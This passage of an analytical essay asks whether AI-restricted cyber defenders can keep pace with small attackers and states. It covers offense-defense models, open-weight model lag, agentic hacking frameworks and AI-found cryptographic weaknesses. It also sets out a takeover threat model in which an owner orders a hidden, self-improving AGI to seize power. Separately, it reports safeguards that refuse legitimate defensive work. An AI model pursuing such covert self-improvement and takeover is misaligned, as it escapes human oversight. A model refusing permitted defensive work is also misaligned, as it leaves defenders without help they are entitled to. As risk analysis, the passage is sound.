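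By contrast, a defender with 200 units can find all 100 flaws even at half effectiveness, so neither the gang nor the rival gets anything. This defender has reached saturation, the point at which it has covered the whole attack surface and further attacking effort gains nothing. The outcome then depends on whether the defender has enough effective effort to cover everything, not on its lead over the attacker. A defender that stays saturated under restrictions can accept them even against a peer, which contradicts the second half of the split thesis. If it has only just enough effort to reach saturation without restrictions, adding them leaves flaws that even a gang could exploit.

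Garfinkel and Dafoe measure this with what they call the ratio-for-success, which is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means an easier attack. If the chosen level is one expected zero-day, an attacker needs 10 units against the unrestricted defender's 90, so the ratio is 90/10 = 9. When the defender's effectiveness is halved, the attacker needs only about 1.8 units, and the ratio rises to 49.5. The gang's 5 units were too few to reach that level against the unrestricted defender, but are well over what it needs against the restricted one.

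### Why more investment first helps the attacker

The table uses the same model to give the rival's expected zero-days in the system with 100 flaws when attacker and defender are equally matched and both keep investing more.

| Effort on each side | Unrestricted defender | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 18.8 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 0 | 25 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has few flaws left to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Restricting the defender doubles the attacker's peak advantage and moves that peak from 50 units of effort to 100, where an unrestricted defender would be completely safe.

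Better AI tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort from both sides, so they move a defender and its rival down the table together. A restricted defender that keeps pace with its rival will eventually be safe, but only after a longer and more dangerous period.

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- Local defence superiority: an attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing.
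- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where it is well ahead.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something significant if it succeeds at one.

Ground invasions seem to meet all four. For example, a front might have ten possible crossing points, and an attacker might need twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If the armies are small and equal, the attacker can break through by massing its troops at two or three points. Once each army is big enough to fill half the front, the attacker can't break through anywhere.

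Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship can't fire unlimited numbers of them at once because they would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target and the ship fires two at every incoming missile, a quarter of the missiles get through on average, which is 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100. With half as many interceptors, the figures are 5 and 50. The ship therefore never becomes safe by increasing its spending in proportion to its attacker's, and the restriction leaves it worse off at every scale.

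Drone swarms are an intermediate case. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so a defender might be able to fill the air around a target with them. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing, terrorism and pathogen attacks to future work. These are some of the methods small actors are most likely to use, so the reassuring result for a saturated defender may not apply to them.

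### Gaps that money doesn't close

Excluded actions prevent the defender from reaching saturation. Suppose that the defender's AI is never allowed to fix 5 of the 100 flaws, perhaps because doing so would mean taking a substation offline, and that nobody else fixes them either. However much the company spends, it misses at least 5% of the flaws, so the gang can expect at least 0.25 zero-days and the rival at least 4.5.

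With an expected 0.25 zero-days, the gang has about a 23% chance of finding at least one. If ten such gangs search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 93%. An attacker needs 20 units of effort to find one zero-day on average, whether the company spends 95 units or 95,000.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the gang searches at random. If the gang learns what the AI isn't allowed to do, it can go straight to the five open flaws and find them all with its 5 units, twenty times as many as it could expect to find otherwise. Developers publish many of their models' restrictions, and an attacker can discover others by testing how the defender reacts. A defender whose AI is restricted therefore has good reason to keep the list of restrictions short and private.

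Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender who tests an AI system in rounds is certain to cover a finite set of possible attacks eventually if three conditions hold: every remaining flaw has at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round, every discovered flaw gets an effective repair, and later updates never undo earlier repairs. With 100 flaws and a minimum chance of 5% per round, 185 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of having covered everything. If restrictions halve the chance to 2.5%, 369 rounds are enough. If they reduce it to zero for even one flaw, the guarantee no longer holds.

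A proportional handicap therefore delays the defender, but an excluded action leaves some attacks permanently uncovered. The guarantee is also limited, even for unrestricted defenders, if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because the AI system can handle ever longer conversations. The defender may then eventually cover each attack without ever having covered all of them at once. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a persistent attacker can keep looking for those still uncovered.

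### Defending every domain while obeying the law

The law also restricts what a defender can do. A private security company can do little outside its clients' systems. The police have wider powers, but generally only after someone has broken a law and only on their own territory. An army can act abroad, but risks starting a war. An AI working for any of these organisations is bound by the same limits. A hostile AI, however, can steal money, break into servers to run more copies of itself and blackmail people into helping it.

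This leads to a pessimistic argument about the most extreme attacks, attempts to take over a country or the world. An attacker might do so through hacking, a biological weapon or mass manipulation. If success in any one domain is enough, the defender has to win in all of them, and a legal gap in one undoes its work in the others. If the outcomes are independent, a defender with a 95% chance of holding each of five domains has only a 77% chance of holding them all.

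Layers of defence, by contrast, favour the defender. If an attacker has to get past five independent layers and each stops it half the time, it succeeds in only about 3% of attempts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" among the attackers' advantages and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" among the defenders'. Both can hold because an attacker can choose which domain to attack but has to get through every layer in it. The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest where a domain has few layers, or where the law forbids the defender from adding another.

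The law also helps defenders. A lawful defender can raise money openly, hire staff and ask the authorities and other companies for help. The police can seize a gang's server even though a company's AI isn't allowed to. Together, a country's institutions may leave small domestic criminals few gaps to exploit. A rival state is beyond the reach of the police, and the institutions that can act against it have to consider whether doing so will start a war. So legal limits probably handicap a defender more against a rival state than against a small attacker, even if the rules in the AI's instructions are exactly the same.

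### What the models leave out

All these formulas take the attacker's effort as given, but attackers decide how hard to try. Restrictions can therefore hurt a defender more than the simple handicap suggests, because they can also make an attack worth attempting. Majumdar and Chavan include this choice in their race model. Their attacker gives up when the defender's speed at finding flaws multiplied by its speed at repairing break-ins passes a threshold. The threshold is higher when the attacker values the break-in more or searches more productively, and lower when searching costs more. A restriction that halves both speeds cuts the product to a quarter. A defender at three times the threshold would then fall to three-quarters of it, and an attacker who had stayed away would now attack and succeed about 13% of the time. A defender that started above four times the threshold would still deter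 the attacker.

States may keep attacking even after a complex attack becomes unprofitable. Bono argues that an attacker who values the target enough will switch to a simpler attack. The switch still helps the defender, because simpler attacks are less powerful.

The handicap also varies. In Bono's model, the attacker's AI makes the defender's less effective, because the attacker adapts to whatever defences are in place. The attacker works on evasion if the defender is good at detecting intruders, and triggers too many alerts if the defender is good at sorting them. A defender who needs human approval is an obvious target for excess alerts. The defender's loss of effectiveness grows with the attacker's investment, so a rival state can probably lower h much further than a gang can.

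The Garfinkel and Dafoe model also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, but real defenders have to test a repair and keep their systems running while they install it, and many are slow to install it. The model covers a single period in which no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding more periods wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, though they hadn't examined this in depth. If developers add flaws faster than the defender removes them, the defender never reaches saturation.

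The model also assumes, for simplicity, that the attacker and defender find unrelated flaws, which probably makes its estimate of the defender's odds too low. Two AI tools may well find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. Restrictions could reduce this benefit if they keep the defender's AI from finding flaws that an unrestricted attacker would find.

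The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for detecting software flaws may also help attackers find and exploit them. If so, some of what a defender invests in D also adds to A. Delaying or limiting the release of these tools can then protect the defender as well as handicap it, and the single number h can't represent both effects.

A and D are also hard to measure. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that investment can mean money, capability or what each side gives up by investing, and these can produce very different ratios. A company that spends 1,000 times as much as a gang may have far less than 1,000 times its hacking ability if the gang has downloaded a good model for free. AI is also changing the ratio. None of the formulas accounts for who the attacker is, so they give a gang and a state the same odds if both put the same effort into an attack, although only the state has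 a territory and an economy to lose.

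## Whether AI narrows the gap between small groups and states

A gang's chance of successfully hacking an electricity company depends on how much hacking ability it can buy, and AI makes that ability cheaper every year. But states and large companies also benefit from the lower prices, so AI could narrow the gap between them and small groups or leave it unchanged.

### Why leaders meet each danger first

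Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper as chips perform more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two consequences. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that an actor who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year.

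Suppose a frontier developer spends $1 billion on training, a smaller company $10 million and a hobbyist $10,000, and that costs fall by a factor of four every year. At first only the frontier developer can build a model that finds zero-days. The company can build one a little over three years later, and the hobbyist after more than eight. But by then the developer's $1 billion buys about 100,000 times as much effective training as it did at the start.

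Large investors therefore tend to encounter each new danger first, and they have a limited time to prepare before others can reproduce it, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. Without thorough testing, developers can waste part of this period by not noticing a dangerous capability until the public already has the model.

The model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and everyone shares new techniques, but the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and may keep some discoveries secret, which widens the gap. It also assumes that people use only AI models they trained themselves. The hobbyist doesn't have to wait eight years if a well-funded company trains a similar model and publishes the weights, so small actors usually lag by months.

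Pilz and colleagues think leaders could use their better models to defend everyone else, but they see two obstacles that matter for a restricted defender. Leaders who put safety ahead of new capabilities may lose some of their advantage. Defending a network may also require letting AI act in real time without human oversight, which a restricted defender does not allow.

### Whether small models catch up

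A lead in performance is worth little once a weaker model is good enough. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will happen widely, because each further increase in computing power improves a model less. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (a factor of 1.4 a year) and better algorithms (2.8). The measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The meek model's loss exceeds the leader's by

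ΔL = A[(g_a g_h)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C₀]^(−α)

Here t is time in years, C₀ is the computing power that $1,000 buys at the start, and g_a, g_h and g_i are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and the leader's budget. The constants A and α come from earlier measurements of how loss falls with computing power. Because α is 0.155, a tenfold increase in computing power removes only about 30% of the loss that training can still remove.

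With these figures, the gap in loss peaks after about 3.3 years, when the leader trains with about 70 times as much computing power as the meek developer. After ten years the leader uses over 300,000 times as much, but the gap in loss has fallen to less than half its peak. Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window", in which rules aimed at a few companies can still work.

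The paper also describes situations in which its argument may fail. The argument assumes that models learn by imitating a fixed body of human text, but newer methods let them learn from trial and error or from data they generate themselves. Even a small difference in skill can decide a contest, such as one between a defender and an intruder.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same MIT group, narrows the claim. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The gap may persist or grow on a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

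The gap between two models can narrow on short tasks while it widens on long ones. Suppose that a small model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and a frontier model in 0.1%, and that one mistake ruins a task. On ten-step tasks, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time. The small model can complete a 69-step task half the time, and the frontier model a 693-step task. Some years later, their error rates are 0.1% and 0.005%. They are now almost equal on ten-step tasks, at 99% and 99.95%, but the tasks they can complete half the time have grown to 693 and almost 14,000 steps.

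This distinction matters more for the split thesis than the average gap between models does. If an attacker needs only a fixed amount of help, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, a small model will eventually provide it, even if better models exist elsewhere. But having the better model still helps when the attacker has to outmanoeuvre an active defender or hit many targets quickly. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where a cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion. The phone would still lose to a stronger engine, so a defender who lets its best AI respond is safer than one who relies on a person for every decision.

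### How far behind the downloadable models are

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag by how long ago the best closed model performed as well as today's best open-weight model. *Open-weight models* collects estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on this index in April 2026, still below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November, so the gap was at least five months. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025.

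In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models on 70 short hacking tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In this attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts this comparison less because it rests on fewer tests.

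CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. *Open-weight models* puts the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Source | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
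| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The two institutes use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

*How far behind are open models* gives a less reassuring estimate for open-weight developers. It uses 17 benchmarks (standard tests) to measure how long open-weight models take to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. The lag is four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. This difference suggests that some open-weight models look better on public benchmarks than they are, though part of it may come from outside companies hosting open-weight models incorrectly.

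The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking tasks by timing ten professionals on them. Since 2024, the length of task that the best models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months lets the closed model handle tasks 1.6 to 2.3 times as long as the open model can. That advantage is useful to a defender but much smaller than the defender's lead in money or staff.

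All these estimates leave out models that developers haven't released. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight developers match it six months after its release, the developer was nine months ahead. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) links to mathematical results from an unreleased research version of Claude. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so there is no release date from which to measure its lead. But only the developer and those it admits get the extra lead, and the electricity company has to defend itself with the models available to it.

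### What the weights leave out

The gang can download the same model as anyone else, but it can't afford to run as many copies as a state. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. RAND's amateur, with $1,000, could afford 21 attempts, and a top-priority state operation with $1 billion could afford more than 21 million. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep an advantage even after their models stop being better, because they can run more copies and run them faster. The gang could run a smaller model on its own hardware, but it would have to wait longer for one as capable. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year.

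A small group that has a model's weights still needs people to collect the ransom, launder it and deal with accomplices who want a larger share. Physical attacks also require hands-on experience. A model can explain a laboratory procedure to a terrorist cell, but the cell needs equipment and materials too, which is why Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and DNA orders.

A small group can get general expertise from an AI model more easily than intelligence about a specific target. The model may be able to explain how substations work but not which one a hospital depends on, or whether the substation's operators left a spare connection open last week. Without a state's informants, the group has to probe the network, and each probe gives the defender a chance to detect it.

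A gang also risks arrest. If each attack carries a 10% chance of arrest, the gang has only a 12% chance of completing 20 attacks without being caught. An intelligence officer working from home territory can usually try again the day after a failed attack.

A stolen copy of a frontier model falls behind as the developer builds better ones. If the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can handle keeps doubling every 5.7 months, then within half a year the developer's newest model will handle tasks about twice as long as the stolen copy can. To keep up, the thief would have to steal a newer model or have the money and researchers to improve the copy. No one can recall published weights, however, so an old model that is already dangerous stays available to everyone.

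### What a modest budget buys

Cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication, is a good field for measuring what AI adds because experts publish the best known attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers shouldn't be able to forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The model's supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but didn't specialise in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

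The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For one small key size, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. This makes the attack more relevant to small attackers, because there may be many other systems that nobody has had the time or expertise to check with existing tools.

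RAND's lone professional has $10,000 and its syndicate has $1 million, so the syndicate could have paid the $100,000 for this attack, but Anthropic had restricted access to the model. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing anything. The result is evidence of what small groups may be able to do once an open-weight model is equally capable, and of what a defender with early access can find before then.

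The record for breaking RSA keys depended more on hardware. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that two researchers broke the public record in September 2026, 16 days apart. The second, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) says that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

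Claude replaced much of the specialist programming but none of the computing, which took thirty GPU-years in ten days, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running day and night. Weis used idle GPUs, but renting them at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $525,000, which a syndicate, but not an amateur, could afford.

In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two further improvements, though 2048-bit keys remained secure. Defenders can therefore avoid this attack by moving to longer keys, without matching an attacker's budget. The organisations at risk are those that still run old equipment and don't know which keys it uses.

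### Could one small group outgrow everyone?

Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes how a small attacker might become powerful. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow human orders and to spread to more and more people. These AGIs would soon be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable and uses the gain to improve itself further. Eventually one owner would tell an AGI to hide, build automated factories, improve itself and take over. The factories could be underground or far from Earth.

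Herd compares the result to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each fears that someone else will attack first, and there is no later round in which to punish the attacker. The least scrupulous owner has the advantage, because more scrupulous owners would not order their AI to build a secret robot army. If this is right, a resource ratio of 1,000 to 1 would not protect anyone for long.

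The argument holds only if the technology spreads before anyone stops it. Herd at first thought that the first owners of AGI would hesitate to carry out a "pivotal act", which prevents others from building more AGIs, because it might fail or start a nuclear war. A commenter found this inconsistent, because if the first attacker can defeat everyone, so can the first owner. Herd replied that even a successful act could be bloody, so responsible owners would put it off. After further discussion, Herd concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread. In that case, a leading developer or a government is most likely to strike first, and a small group may never get the chance.

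The small group's AI also has to improve faster than the leaders' AI. The group starts behind because it gets its AI later, and it has less computing power to improve it with. If the leader's AI is twice as capable and both double in capability every six months, the leader's AI stays twice as capable. But if the leader's restrictions slow its AI to one doubling a year, the small group catches up after twelve months and then pulls ahead. So the argument is more worrying for a defender who limits how fast its AI improves than for one who limits only what its AI may do.

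A group that grows fast is hard to hide. A few people with a model on a rented server may escape notice, but a thousand GPUs need a supplier and a lot of electricity, and factories need land, machines and raw materials. The group must stay hidden until it is strong enough to win, so it has to hide best when it is largest. Robots could make this easier by replacing workers who might talk. But the group needs a good deal of industry before it can build a secret industry, and Herd doesn't explain in detail how the group would get it. An AI that found a way to improve itself greatly with little extra hardware would remove much of this difficulty.

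The claim that the first to strike probably wins combines winning with causing a catastrophe. To win, the group must disable every rival that could retaliate, but it can cause a catastrophe just by doing enough damage. Herd is right that it's easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to prevent one. A group that didn't care about surviving could also skip most of the hiding and growing. Causing a catastrophe is therefore more plausible for a small actor than winning, and it depends on whether the particular weapon favours attack.

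The risk of an attack also depends on how many people own such an AI. If each owner has a 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year is about 9% with nine owners, the number of nuclear-armed states. With a thousand owners, an attack is almost certain. Herd thinks the world might survive a handful of government-controlled systems for a while, and hopes their owners would agree to ban further development and enforce the ban. The argument gives a strong reason not to let self-improving AI spread freely, though it doesn't establish that a small group would overtake a state.

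### The lag as a deadline

Defenders can use the lag to estimate when open-weight models will match capabilities that already exist. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models follow after four to seven months, they should reach that level between August and November 2026. If they take eight to ten months, the lag found on private benchmarks, they would reach it between December 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match these jumps, so the dates are planning assumptions, and a careful defender would act as if the earliest date had already passed.

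The electricity company can't use the whole lag. Suppose the lag is six months and the company needs four months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. If it gets access on the day of release, it finishes two months before the lag ends. If it first spends three months deciding whether the model is safe to use, it finishes one month too late. It also finishes one month too late if human approvals stretch the repairs from four months to seven.

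Postponing a release for everyone may do less harm to defenders. Open-weight developers train their models partly on the outputs of released models, so the postponement can delay them too. A gang that relies on open-weight models then has to wait along with the company it targets, but a rival state that builds its own frontier models does not have to wait.

Some deadlines are much shorter. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the web browser Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker with this model doesn't have to discover the flaw, because the fix shows where it was. The defender has only the time between the fix's publication and its installation, and waiting until Monday for an approval may use up all of it.

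After a deadline passes, the company can still have a better model than the gang and can use it to look for intruders. A better model doesn't help when a fixed amount of AI assistance is enough for an attacker to do the damage. Against a terrorist cell that wants to make a pathogen, defenders need barriers that still work after the cell downloads a model, such as DNA order screening, and these must be in place before the weights become public.

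## Small attackers in cyberspace

In hacking, some of these deadlines have already passed. Throughout the autumn of 2026, criminals used downloaded models to attack organisations whose own AI still refused some tasks and needed human approval for others. These attacks are the best evidence so far on whether a capability-restricted defender can hold off small attackers.

### What the attackers used

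Many of them used agentic offensive frameworks. A person gives the framework a goal, and a language model divides it into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and chooses what to try next, often against many targets at once. Developers originally designed this software for red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

The best-known framework, ARTEX, came out in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

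On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to frameworks running on cheap open-weight models or on illegally resold access to closed ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

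CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reached the same view in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The agency has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts.

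The uplift can be large for a beginner and small for a professional gang, at least for each attack. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. This seems to conflict with the NCSC's assessment, but the NCSC was comparing the tools with what a typical attacker already had, and a beginner starts with much less.

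The gang gains mainly by attacking more companies. Suppose one company in 200 has left an access key exposed. A gang that can check 20 companies a month by hand will find a victim about every ten months. If a framework lets it check 2,000 a month, it will find about ten victims a month, even though the attack is no more sophisticated and the companies are no easier to break into.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to the whole class of tools. It said attackers had been running such campaigns since at least October, against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. In the notice, the FBI did not say how many incidents had occurred. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that it also announced no arrests and identified no attackers. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose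 the targets and supervised the work.

### How large the rise was

Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal information in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole previous financial year, according to official figures in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 reports a day, up from ten in September. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher. But a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers.

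It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis of the Japanese data, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office was more cautious and considered it possible that attackers used AI to research targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026).

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, and most reported large increases. The table shows some of their answers, from Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

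| Firm | What it saw in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls for response teams from regular customers |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than double its 2026 average |
| Kroll | 72% more incidents than a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | 41% more incidents, but no more severe ones |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | 27% more incidents |
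| Sophos | No more incidents, but 23% more billable hours |
| Huntress | No more incidents |

These firms sell protection against attacks, so they have some interest in reporting a surge, which makes the flat figures from Sophos and Huntress more credible. Rapid7's answer is the most useful for the split thesis. It saw minor break-ins multiply while serious ones stayed level, as we would expect if AI mostly lets small actors repeat ordinary attacks on more targets. A few attacks that month were still enormous, including the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

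### Why the attackers may soon have better tools

The NCSC's finding that attackers had gained no new capability applies to the tools they had in November. A week later, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) in response to a test of much stronger models.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts it with an earlier simulation of a weakly defended network, which no model completed until April 2026. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy for the models to find. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its median attempt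 took 15.4 hours and cost $168. RAND's amateur, who has $1,000, could afford five attempts at that price.

That amateur can't do this yet, because AISI switched off the model's safeguards for the test. The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial internal access than AISI intended.

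Even so, the NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet basic government standards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that it expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on how far they lag behind closed models. It also says any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

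In its annual review, the NCSC judges it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), forecasts that attackers' goals will stay much the same while their speed, scale and efficiency increase. In the same review, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems, can change them and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. It warns, however, that they will have to invest to realise this advantage.

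### Finding the flaws

To use that advantage, defenders must find flaws, write fixes, ship them to users and get them installed. They must also notice intruders and recover from successful attacks. A ban on offensive actions matters mainly for finding flaws.

AI has already made finding software flaws much faster. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has barely changed.

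Even if the percentage of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number they exploit rises as the total grows. If the 2025 total was a little under 50,000, attackers exploited about 700 of those flaws, compared with about 1,400 in 2026. Because the percentage is small, defenders can concentrate on a small minority of flaws, provided they can tell which ones attackers will use. An AI can help to rank the flaws without attacking anything.

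The British government has also used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. It planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot, then extended it to live systems, where the project found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. An AI can read code and settings without being allowed to attack anything. But confirming a suspected flaw often requires a trial attack on a copy of the system, which safeguards may block. Without that trial, software maintainers receive more false alarms and have less time for real flaws.

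### Early access, and defenders who get refused

Developers try to solve this by giving defenders they trust a head start, through access that the public doesn't have. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, chosen organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue does much the same with Astra.

There is strong evidence that such access helps defenders find flaws. Anthropic's public ledger lists thousands of flaws found by its AI, and Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK before anyone had deployed it. But each additional user is also another possible route to a restricted model. Mythos, for example, was reportedly accessed through a contractor.

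Defenders outside these programmes complain that the safeguards block them as well as criminals. OpenAI has conceded that Astra would refuse some legitimate work. AISI had to disable the safeguards to measure what the models could do, so an electricity company that wanted to run the same $168 test on its own network would probably run into refusals on an ordinary account. Neither this evidence nor Astra's score on jailbreak tests shows how often legitimate work is refused.

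The pattern of refusals probably matters more than their number. Scattered refusals are only a proportional handicap, because the engineer can rephrase the question and lose just a few minutes. If the model always refuses to confirm a certain kind of flaw, confirming that kind of flaw with the model is an excluded action.

A refused defender can still download an open-weight model or run one of the frameworks, which would put it on equal terms with the gang. A large company might do this within a week, but a small one often has nobody who could set up the software safely and is less likely to have a place in an early-access programme.

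### Writing and shipping the fixes

Many of the flaws that AI finds have not been fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, only about 4% had been fixed. The real share may be higher, because some reports were presumably recent and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

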